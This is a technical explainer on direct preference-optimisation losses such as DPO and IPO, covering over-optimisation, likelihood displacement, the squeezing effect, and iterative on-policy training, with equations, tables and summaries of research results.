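$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The IPO loss for a pair is therefore $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is $h = 5$, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 148. If $h$ rises above 5, the gradient pulls it back. At $\beta = 0.5$ the target falls to 1, so $\beta$ again controls how far the policy moves. For a single pair at $\beta = 0.1$, the two losses have these optima:

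| Share of labels favouring $y^+$ | Best $h$ under DPO | Best $h$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

IPO also limits how strongly a policy can learn superficial differences between sources. In the earlier stock-phrase example, the DPO optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds of a response with the phrase over one without it by a factor of more than ten trillion. The IPO optimum still raises them, but only by a factor of about 100.

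If a label is wrong, IPO still moves the policy towards the worse response, although only up to the target. Every pair with a single label has the same target, whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better. IPO's derivation assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution $\mu$, which isn't true when one source supplies all the chosen responses and another supplies all the rejected ones. The target for such pairs is still finite, but the loss no longer corresponds exactly to the win-probability objective.

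*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a policy can reach the fixed target and still favour the rejected response. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 20 lower than the rejected one, the difference is still 15 at $h = 5$, where the IPO loss is zero. Off-policy text easily produces differences of this size. They are not always a fault, because a long, good answer naturally has a lower total probability than a short, poor one.

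IPO also controls only the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO does not keep each response's probability near its reference value. If the chosen response's log-ratio is −40 and the rejected one's is −45, $h$ is 5 and the loss is zero, although both responses have become far less probable.

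### Over-optimisation in language models

The IPO paper tested its loss only on problems with a handful of possible responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared it with DPO and SLiC on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. SLiC uses a hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\beta h)$, which falls as $h$ grows and stays at zero once $h$ reaches $1/\beta$. Their version of IPO also had a target of $1/\beta$ for $h$, which is twice the target in the original IPO loss.

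The training data consisted of 92,000 human-labelled pairs of Reddit post summaries. Rafailov and colleagues first applied SFT to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, then trained each model with every loss at seven values of $\beta$. Each run made one pass through the data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. At several points during training, the models summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared their summaries with the dataset's own.

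They wanted to know whether these methods show over-optimisation, in which a policy's measured objective keeps improving while the quality of its responses stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had studied this for methods that use a separate reward model. Gao et al. used one reward model in place of human judges, trained a second on its labels, and measured how the first model's score changed as they optimised against the second.

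All three direct methods produced a similar pattern. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curve with a formula from the earlier reward-model research:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The first term dominates for small $d$, so the win rate rises, while for larger $d$ the logarithm bends the curve downwards. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The results are therefore better evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this exact formula.

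With the weaker KL constraints, models generally did best at the checkpoint a quarter of the way through the single pass, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, this checkpoint came after about 180 updates, shortly after the 150-update warm-up. The policy had not yet been trained on any pair twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. It could still have learned features that recur across many pairs and exaggerated them.

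IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, which performed similarly to each other. It also usually stayed closer to the reference model, and the largest model showed little or no decline with it. SLiC, like IPO, stops rewarding a larger $h$ beyond a finite point, so removing the incentive for an infinite gap is not enough by itself to prevent over-optimisation. One possible reason for IPO's advantage is that its squared loss pulls back pairs that overshoot, while SLiC's loss leaves them where they are.

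Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost immediately. Correcting for response length, a common shortcut in preference data, changed the relation between divergence and win rate, but win rate still declined. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on dialogue data.

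These win rates measure overall preference, so they don't show how much of the decline came from a loss of fluency. The labels came from humans, so the problem is not specific to synthetic data.

### Heavy training on one batch

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, tested language models for a more extreme form of overfitting called primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early examples that impairs later learning. Researchers had already observed this bias in other kinds of reinforcement learning.

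Liu and colleagues trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on mathematics pairs. One copy received ordinary training, with one update per batch. The other received 200 updates on one small batch before ordinary training on the remaining data. They tracked both copies on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The copy given 200 updates on one batch did not recover in mathematics, even after training on all the data. Both copies also changed somewhat in subjects outside the training data, such as health and psychology. Liu and colleagues interpret this as forgetting.

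The experiment shows that early overfitting can outlast a normal round of DPO, but the conditions were severe. In the paper's other mathematics experiments, one pass through 8,000 pairs at the default batch size of 128 takes about 63 updates. If the priming experiment used a similar amount of data, the 200 initial updates on a small batch lasted about three times as long as the training meant to repair the damage. Longer recovery training might have changed the result. Liu and colleagues don't give the size of the small batch, and they didn't compare these initial updates with 200 extra updates on varied data, which would show how much of the damage came from repetition.

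The default $\beta$ was also only 0.01. At that value, the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ in the gradient weight falls only from 0.5 at $h = 0$ to 0.27 at $h = 100$, so a pair still has a strong effect long after the policy has learned to rank it correctly.

One possible mechanism is a loss of plasticity, in which the network becomes less able to learn from new data. In separate DPO runs, Liu and colleagues measured the share of neurons whose activity hardly varied between tokens. This share rose from 7% to 59% over 200 steps in a Llama model. In a Qwen model, it rose from 15% to 44% by step 40 but then fell to 26%, so the evidence for a steady loss is mixed. Their remedy is to reuse the data and periodically apply partial resets to the model.

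### Early stopping, low learning rates and few epochs

An infinite optimum is harmful only if training gets far enough towards it. For an isolated pair under plain gradient descent, the updates shrink as $h$ grows, and $h$ eventually increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising $h$ from 50 to 73 takes roughly ten times as many steps as reaching 50. A short run can therefore stop at a moderate $h$ even though the loss has no minimum at any finite $h$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to curb the problem.

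Mathematics results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice of loss may matter little in such short runs. After one epoch (one pass through the data), IPO did no better than DPO on any of three small models. Average scores across six benchmarks were 26.0 for IPO and 26.1 for DPO with Llama, 37.0 and 37.1 with Qwen, and 20.5 and 22.2 with Phi-3.

The same paper tested larger values of $\beta$, which should slow the drift in a finite run. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the Llama model's average score from 26.1 to 27.5, and raising it to 0.1 increased the Qwen model's from 37.1 to 39.4. However, these gains came entirely from the two smallest benchmarks, AMC23 and AIME24, where one problem is worth 2.5 and 3.3 points respectively. The average over the other four benchmarks fell slightly for both models. These results are weak evidence that a stronger penalty helps.

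*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives a more general argument for short training. If a pretrained model starts close to the desired solution, it needs little training to get there, while the approximation errors in the analysis accumulate with every epoch. The theory covers fine-tuning in general rather than preference losses, and its optimal stopping time can't be computed in practice.

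Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They ran DPO for several epochs on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. On every base model they tested, the win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell substantially, whereas in the Reddit experiments the decline could begin after a quarter of an epoch. The studies differ in models, data and training settings, so neither shows how many epochs would be safe elsewhere.

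The usual way to decide when to stop training is to watch the loss on held-out pairs. Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest held-out loss did not select the best checkpoint, perhaps because a few confident mistakes dominate this loss. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with an $h$ of −50 adds as much loss as about 750 pairs with an $h$ of 50. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between DPO's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking pairs.

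The decline in the Reddit experiments occurred despite a low learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and only a single epoch of training. Rafailov and colleagues used the same rate in every run, so their results can't show whether a lower rate would have raised the peak or only delayed the decline.

Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not an effective solution, but their test rules out only stopping by held-out loss. Developers could instead generate responses at each checkpoint and keep the one with the highest win rate. This requires extra sampling and judging, and it could still miss a decline if the judge has the same biases as the model that labelled the training pairs.

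## How training moves probability to text in neither response

Because DPO, IPO and SLiC constrain only the gap $h$, both responses in a pair can become less probable while the loss decreases. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability removed from the pair goes to responses outside it.

Suppose a policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.30, the rejected one 0.20 and all other responses 0.50. If training changes these to 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89, $h$ rises to 1.9 and the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.60, even though the chosen response is now a third as likely as before. Which other responses gain probability depends on the network, and researchers have proposed two main explanations of where the probability goes.

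### Likelihood displacement

In likelihood displacement, the chosen responses lose probability as the loss falls. Razin and colleagues call this benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, interactions between many training examples, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement needs any of these by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompts were statements that the model had to agree or disagree with. After one epoch of SFT, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and they repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs:

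| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
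| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

The "other spellings" differ only in capitals or a leading space. Llama's probability of answering "Yes" fell almost to zero, but the tokens that replaced it meant the same thing, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. The harmful cases came from pairs of responses with similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never". The results were similar without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

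The explanation lies in how the network computes its scores. The last layer holds a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and the token's score, or logit, is the inner product of $W_z$ with a vector that represents the text so far. DPO increases the gap between two logits, so it moves this text vector in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. Every other token's logit then changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

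The subtraction removes what the two tokens have in common. "No" and "Never" both express negation, so the remaining direction may have little to do with negation and may point more towards "Yes" than towards "No".

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this can happen. The first number represents negation and the second how ordinary the word is as an answer. If "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1), the direction is (−0.5, 1). A step of size 1 raises the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Yes" by 1.5, and lowers that of "Never" by 0.75. A token loses probability if its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average. With starting probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", the average rise is 0.54. The logit of "No" rises by only 0.5, so "No" becomes less likely even though it is the chosen token.

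Training also updates the token vectors themselves, which raises the chosen token's logit. Displacement occurs only when the first effect outweighs this one.

### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, the representations of the text at each position also matter. Razin and colleagues add up the text vectors at every position of the chosen response to get $S^+$, do the same for the rejected response to get $S^-$, and compute a similarity score:

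$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, even if their wording differs.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. For each model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their final text vectors, did not predict displacement.

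However, the score partly measures length. Text vectors from current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer, so the ranking experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of similarity and length.

Displacement did the most damage in a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, who tried to make Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. In one case described in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference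 Alignment* (2026), Gemma first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and the probability moved to compliant responses. These pairs were on-policy when training began, so sampling from the model doesn't prevent displacement. When Razin and colleagues trained on off-policy pairs of human-labelled responses from a range of other models, the chosen responses became more probable and the refusal rate did not collapse.

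The proposed filter keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores after adjusting for length. It prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Discarding at least 85% of the data is wasteful, although the discarded pairs are easy to replace if a model wrote and labelled them. Most low-scoring pairs contained one refusal and one compliant response, so a developer with a reliable refusal classifier might get much of the benefit by removing pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply.

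### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation, which applies even if the tokens have nothing in common. It comes from the softmax. The log-probability of a token $y$ is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary, so a gradient step that lowers it changes every logit:

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - s(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq y$$

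Here $s$ is the step size and $p_i$ is token $i$'s current probability. The logit of each other token rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely one gains most. Exponentiating the logits then magnifies the difference.

The table follows four tokens through one step of size 5. The middle columns show what happens when training pushes down D, the least likely token, and the last column shows the result of pushing down A instead:

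| Token | Before | Logit change (D pushed down) | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +3.00 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | +1.50 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.45 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.01 | −4.95 | 0.000005 | 0.007 |

D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, yet A's rose by 0.29. Almost all of that increase came from B and C, which might both have been reasonable continuations. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

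A step of size 5 is large, but the same pattern appears with small steps. To a first approximation, token $i$ gains probability if

$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The right-hand side is the average probability of a token sampled from the model, 0.46 in this example. When training pushes down D, $p_y$ is 0.01 and only A satisfies the inequality. When it pushes down A, $p_y$ is 0.60 and every other token satisfies it, so they all gain probability at first. This is why an unlikely rejected token causes the most squeezing. Off-policy responses contain more unlikely tokens than the model's own samples.

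Ren and Sutherland prove two of these results for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns: the token that training pushes down always loses probability, and the most likely other token always gains probability. They describe the other results as tendencies.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportional rise in logits for reinforcement learning, except that there the push also shrinks in proportion to the rejected token's probability. DPO's push depends on $h$ instead, so even a very unlikely off-policy response receives the full push at the start of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", for which DPO's weighting often fails to reduce the push enough.

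### Why the terms cancel in a shared context

DPO also pushes up the chosen response's probability, which can offset the squeezing. Where both responses have the same preceding text, the two pushes act on the same logits. Raising the chosen token subtracts $s\,p_i$ from every logit and lowering the rejected one adds it back, leaving only $+s$ for the chosen token and $-s$ for the rejected one. If B is chosen and D rejected in the example above, B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.98. If both responses have the same token at that position, the logits there don't change.

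After the first token that differs, the responses have different preceding text, so the pushes act on different sets of logits. Only the downward push acts directly on the logits for the rejected response, so squeezing can occur there. Squeezing can then spread to the chosen response because the network uses the same parameters for both.

In the one-token experiments, both tokens followed the same prompt, so squeezing can't explain the results, which depend on tokens having related vectors. Some researchers use "displacement" and "squeezing" interchangeably, as in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). It is clearer to treat displacement as an outcome and squeezing as one possible cause.

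Interactions between pairs are another possible cause. In their study of sampling quality, Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and found that the chosen response and responses similar to it became more likely. When they trained on many pairs together, updates from one pair affected related responses in others, and they suggest that this interference can lower the chosen responses' probability. The one-token experiments show that displacement can occur without such interference, but interference could make it worse.

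### Tracking the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs and tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated sentences. Every kind of response became less likely over several epochs of DPO.

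They then looked at the most likely token at each position along the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, a larger increase than that of the chosen responses during SFT. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85.

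A short training run might end before the chosen responses' log-probability starts to fall. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), it rose slowly under a small Qwen model before declining, while the rejected responses' log-probability fell throughout.

Ren and Sutherland also tested whether making the rejected responses more likely before DPO would reduce the squeezing. They ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, then ordinary DPO. The most likely tokens gained less probability, and the other responses lost theirs more slowly. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with a model given ordinary SFT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

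This is the most direct evidence that squeezing harms responses, but the extra SFT also doubled the number of supervised examples. A control with the same amount of extra SFT on other text would show whether the gain came from raising the probability of the rejected responses.

### The 3D-properties experiments

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in DPO's decline. First, the rejected response's probability drops sharply. Training then mostly suppresses rejected responses instead of improving chosen ones, and finally probability spreads to responses outside the dataset.

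They derive the first two from the loss's gradients with respect to the two probabilities, which are in the ratio

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, an absolute change in the rejected response's probability affects the loss 100 times as much as the same change in the chosen response's probability. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected response's probability, $\pi^-$, approaches zero.

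The argument is weaker than it looks, because training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. The two gradients are equal and opposite when taken with respect to log-probabilities. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens' logits are similar in size.

They showed all three stages in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it to the two unseen ones. Dispersion was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses started fairly likely, as on-policy responses would. However, the network trained on the same few examples for hundreds of epochs, whereas language models usually train for one to three.

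They also trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters for one epoch on mathematics problems. The chosen responses came from either the 33-billion-parameter model or the dataset's reference solutions, and the rejected ones from either that model or a Qwen model. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token, calculated from the values that Yan and colleagues report:

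| Chosen / rejected source | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Reference / Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Reference / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

In this experiment, displacement was not a sign of a worse policy. Both responses became less likely only when Baichuan had written both, and those policies did best on the tests. Their share of answers with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% for the smaller model and from 44.5% to 47.5% for the larger one. In every setting with text from another source, the chosen responses became more likely, yet the smaller model's score fell as low as 26.8%.

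The first row is on-policy only for the larger model. The smaller model trained on the same responses but assigned them a much lower average log-probability, −0.92 per token compared with −0.36 for the larger model.

Yan and colleagues emphasise instead that the rejected responses lost probability most slowly in the best setting, but the size of the loss doesn't predict the other results. For the smaller model, the rejected responses' probability fell most in a setting that scored 32.9%, slightly above the starting model, and fell less than half as much in the setting with the lowest score. The log-probabilities also cover only the chosen and rejected responses, so they don't show whether probability in the language models dispersed as it did in the small network.

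### Repetition

Squeezing may explain why some models repeat themselves after DPO. As the most likely token at each position takes a larger share of the probability, sampling returns to the same few continuations more often, which Ren and Sutherland suggest makes repeated phrases more common. Squeezing would also strengthen the model's habits from before DPO, because the tokens that gain probability were already the most likely.

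They measured the rise in the most likely tokens' probability, but only inferred its link to repetition. They took these measurements on the chosen responses rather than on text that the policy generated. They show two examples of degenerate output and say that such responses were less common with their extended SFT, but give no count. They also excluded degenerate responses from their win rates, so those figures don't show how much repetition the extended SFT prevented.

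Other evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. The unlikelihood baseline in the original DPO experiments lowered the probability of rejected text without DPO's weighting, and its output mostly repeated the word "when". Slamming, a 2025 paper on training a speech language model on one GPU in a day, reports repeated patterns in the model's output after DPO. The repetition could also come from the training pairs, for example if the chosen responses were repetitive.

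The *3D-Properties* experiments did not measure repetition either. They scored Chinese poems and slogans, mostly on formal requirements such as rhyme and length. DPO improved all seven scores over the starting model, although PPO did better than DPO on six. A direct test would vary how likely the rejected responses are before DPO, then count repeated phrases in the text each policy generates.

### When displacement is harmless or useful

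A good chosen response can lose probability to equally good ones. A reference answer is one of many ways to answer a question, so a policy that improves may become less likely to reproduce it word for word. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless in that setting.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) compared the probability of the chosen responses with the quality of the policy's own responses. They trained Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. They then used a reward model to compare the policies' responses to 433 prompts with those of other models. The best policies usually gave the chosen responses a middling probability. Neither the highest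 probability nor the widest gap in probability between chosen and rejected responses produced the best results.

Policies that gave the chosen responses a lower probability also tended to write more varied text across prompts. Shi and colleagues argue that this variety helps a policy to generalise, up to a point. But policies that gave the chosen responses a higher probability did better on factual questions, so the best level may depend on the task. These are correlations across training settings and checkpoints, so they don't show that lowering the probability of the chosen responses caused any improvement.

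Shi and colleagues tracked the ten most likely tokens at each position to tell when displacement becomes harmful. With DPO and IPO, probability first spread more evenly among these ten and then began to concentrate on a few of them, often at about the time the win rate started to fall. Only the later concentration resembles squeezing.

With the hinge loss, by contrast, the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens kept becoming more even while their total fell, so sampling more often picked a token outside the ten. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model switch languages mid-response. Their experiments linked the change to lower win rates, but they didn't measure how often models switched languages. Odd text could therefore come from probability spreading too widely as well as concentrating too much.

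Newer work also gives reasons to keep lowering the probability of rejected responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO update that raises the probability of chosen responses from the part that lowers that of rejected ones. The lowering part initially worked against the overall changes DPO was making, but later in training it helped to shape behaviour outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that this may contribute to DPO generalising better than SFT. *Gradient-Gated DPO* also treats these lowering updates as essential to preference learning, and proposes weakening them only once a rejected response is extremely unlikely.

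Losses designed to prevent displacement, such as DPO-Shift and those in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), could therefore remove some useful changes along with the harmful ones. A higher probability for the chosen responses is not enough to show that such a loss works, because the text the policy generates may not have improved.

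## Training on the model's own outputs

When DPO shifts probability to responses outside the training pairs, a fixed dataset can't correct the result, but training on new samples from the current policy can. For example, if the policy has become repetitive, some new samples will be repetitive too, and a judge that detects this can mark them as rejected. Many developers therefore replace the pairs several times during training. This works only if the judge detects the fault and the policy also produces better responses.

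### Iterative DPO

The usual procedure repeats five steps:

1. Draw two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every response with a reward model or another judge.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Update the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. Return to step 1, using the updated policy to write the next responses.

In their 2026 analysis of on-policy DPO, Kim and colleagues trained for three to five rounds, sampling new responses to every prompt in each round. The preference pairs therefore drift off-policy as the model trains within a round, until the next round replaces them. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually samples new responses for every update.

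Developers must also choose a reference model for the later rounds. They can keep the original one or replace it with the policy from the previous round. Kim and colleagues argue against replacing it, because the effect of the reward then compounds. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $K$ rounds the exact solution is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

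Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.02$. With enough rounds, nearly all the probability goes to the single response with the highest reward. If the reference model instead stays fixed, every round has the same optimum.

They looked for this effect in REBEL, a related method that fits the policy's log-ratios to differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference. REBEL's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8% to 43.8% over three rounds, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the compounding reached 44.1% in the fifth round. This pattern fits the argument, but the drop and the gap between the two versions are each only about one percentage point.

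*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that some developers train on the policy's own preference pairs from the start, while others train on off-policy pairs first.

### Coverage

Coverage describes whether the data include the responses the policy may need to move towards. Suppose the best policy would give a worked example in 20% of its answers, but the starting policy does so in only 0.1%. If each pair consists of two samples from the starting policy, about one pair in 500 contains a worked example. If the first round of training raises the rate to 2%, about one pair in 25 contains one in the next batch, which therefore provides far more information about whether worked examples are better.

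Kim and colleagues define coverage in terms of features, which are numbers that describe a response. A pair provides information about a feature only if its two responses differ in that feature, so their definition uses variance. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the smallest number for which

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big(v \cdot \phi(x,y)\big) \le C\; \text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big(v \cdot \phi(x,y)\big)$$

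holds in every direction $v$, averaged over prompts. Here $\phi$ is the vector of features, $\pi$ is the policy that writes the responses, and $\pi^*$ is the target, the best policy under the RLHF objective. A low $C$ means good coverage.

Their main result concerns the distance $r_k$ between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds. With $n$ pairs per round, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the next distance is

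$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient among policies within distance $r$ of the target. A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so its samples make the next update more accurate, which in turn improves coverage again.

An invented example shows how quickly this can work. It starts at a distance of 3, sets $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the loosest bound in the analysis, and uses $n = 200$. The last column applies the same formula to an offline learner that receives equally many pairs, all from the starting policy:

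| Batches used | Coverage coefficient of latest on-policy batch | Distance, on-policy | Distance, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The offline learner would need more than 300 batches to match the on-policy learner after four. But on-policy sampling still needs a large enough first batch. With 40 pairs per batch instead of 200, the first bound would be 3.2, so the formula would no longer guarantee progress. Fresh sampling can't help if the starting policy almost never produces the responses that matter.

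The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy depends on the features in a simple way, and that every round finds the exact minimum of the loss. Kim and colleagues also show that a mixed sampler could remove the dependence on coverage. This sampler draws half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to vary in every direction, and needs only two rounds. Their language-model experiments don't test it.

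Those experiments compare on-policy DPO with ordinary DPO. For summaries of Reddit posts, a small Pythia model went through five rounds of on-policy DPO, while the comparison model trained with ordinary DPO for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model's win rate rose markedly across the rounds, while the comparison model's win rate levelled off early and fell after the first epoch.

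They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Three epochs on fixed data gave 41.3%, which on-policy training exceeded only from the second round.

In the summary experiment, the on-policy model also trained on five times as many different pairs. The other model trained on each pair five times, so repetition could explain part of the gap.

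### Testing explanations for the online–offline gap

Tang and colleagues designed their experiments to separate such explanations. They used four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons between chatbots. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, rather than human judges, relabelled the pairs in each dataset and later scored the finished policies.

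The offline policies, which had 770 million parameters, were trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, a second preference model of the same size was first trained on those pairs and then used to label fresh samples during policy training. Both approaches used the IPO loss and the same original comparisons, so the online policies had no extra information about the large model's preferences.

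The online policies did better than the offline policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. Both kinds of policy eventually got worse as the divergence grew.

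Online training may do better simply because it encounters a wider range of responses. One experiment tested this by reusing every pair from an online run for offline training, in random order. This did little better than ordinary offline training on three datasets, although it came close to online training on the chatbot comparisons. Shuffling the data only slightly did no harm, which suggests that samples can be somewhat out of date.

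The coverage theory can't explain why shuffling matters, because it assumes that every round reaches the exact minimum of the loss, which doesn't depend on the order of the data. Something about how networks learn from a limited number of updates must also contribute.

Another possibility is that the original responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs from the final online policies, which had high win rates, and had the large preference model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy. This may be because DPO and IPO learn from the difference between the two responses, so any strength that the responses share cancels out.

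They also asked whether offline policies do worse because they rank responses less accurately than a separate preference model. The preference models were more accurate, but the offline policies' ranking accuracy had little relation to their win rate. The gap between online and offline training also persisted with larger policies and with a loss more like SFT. Offline training improved when the pairs came from a policy close to the starting one, which imitates the first stage of online training.

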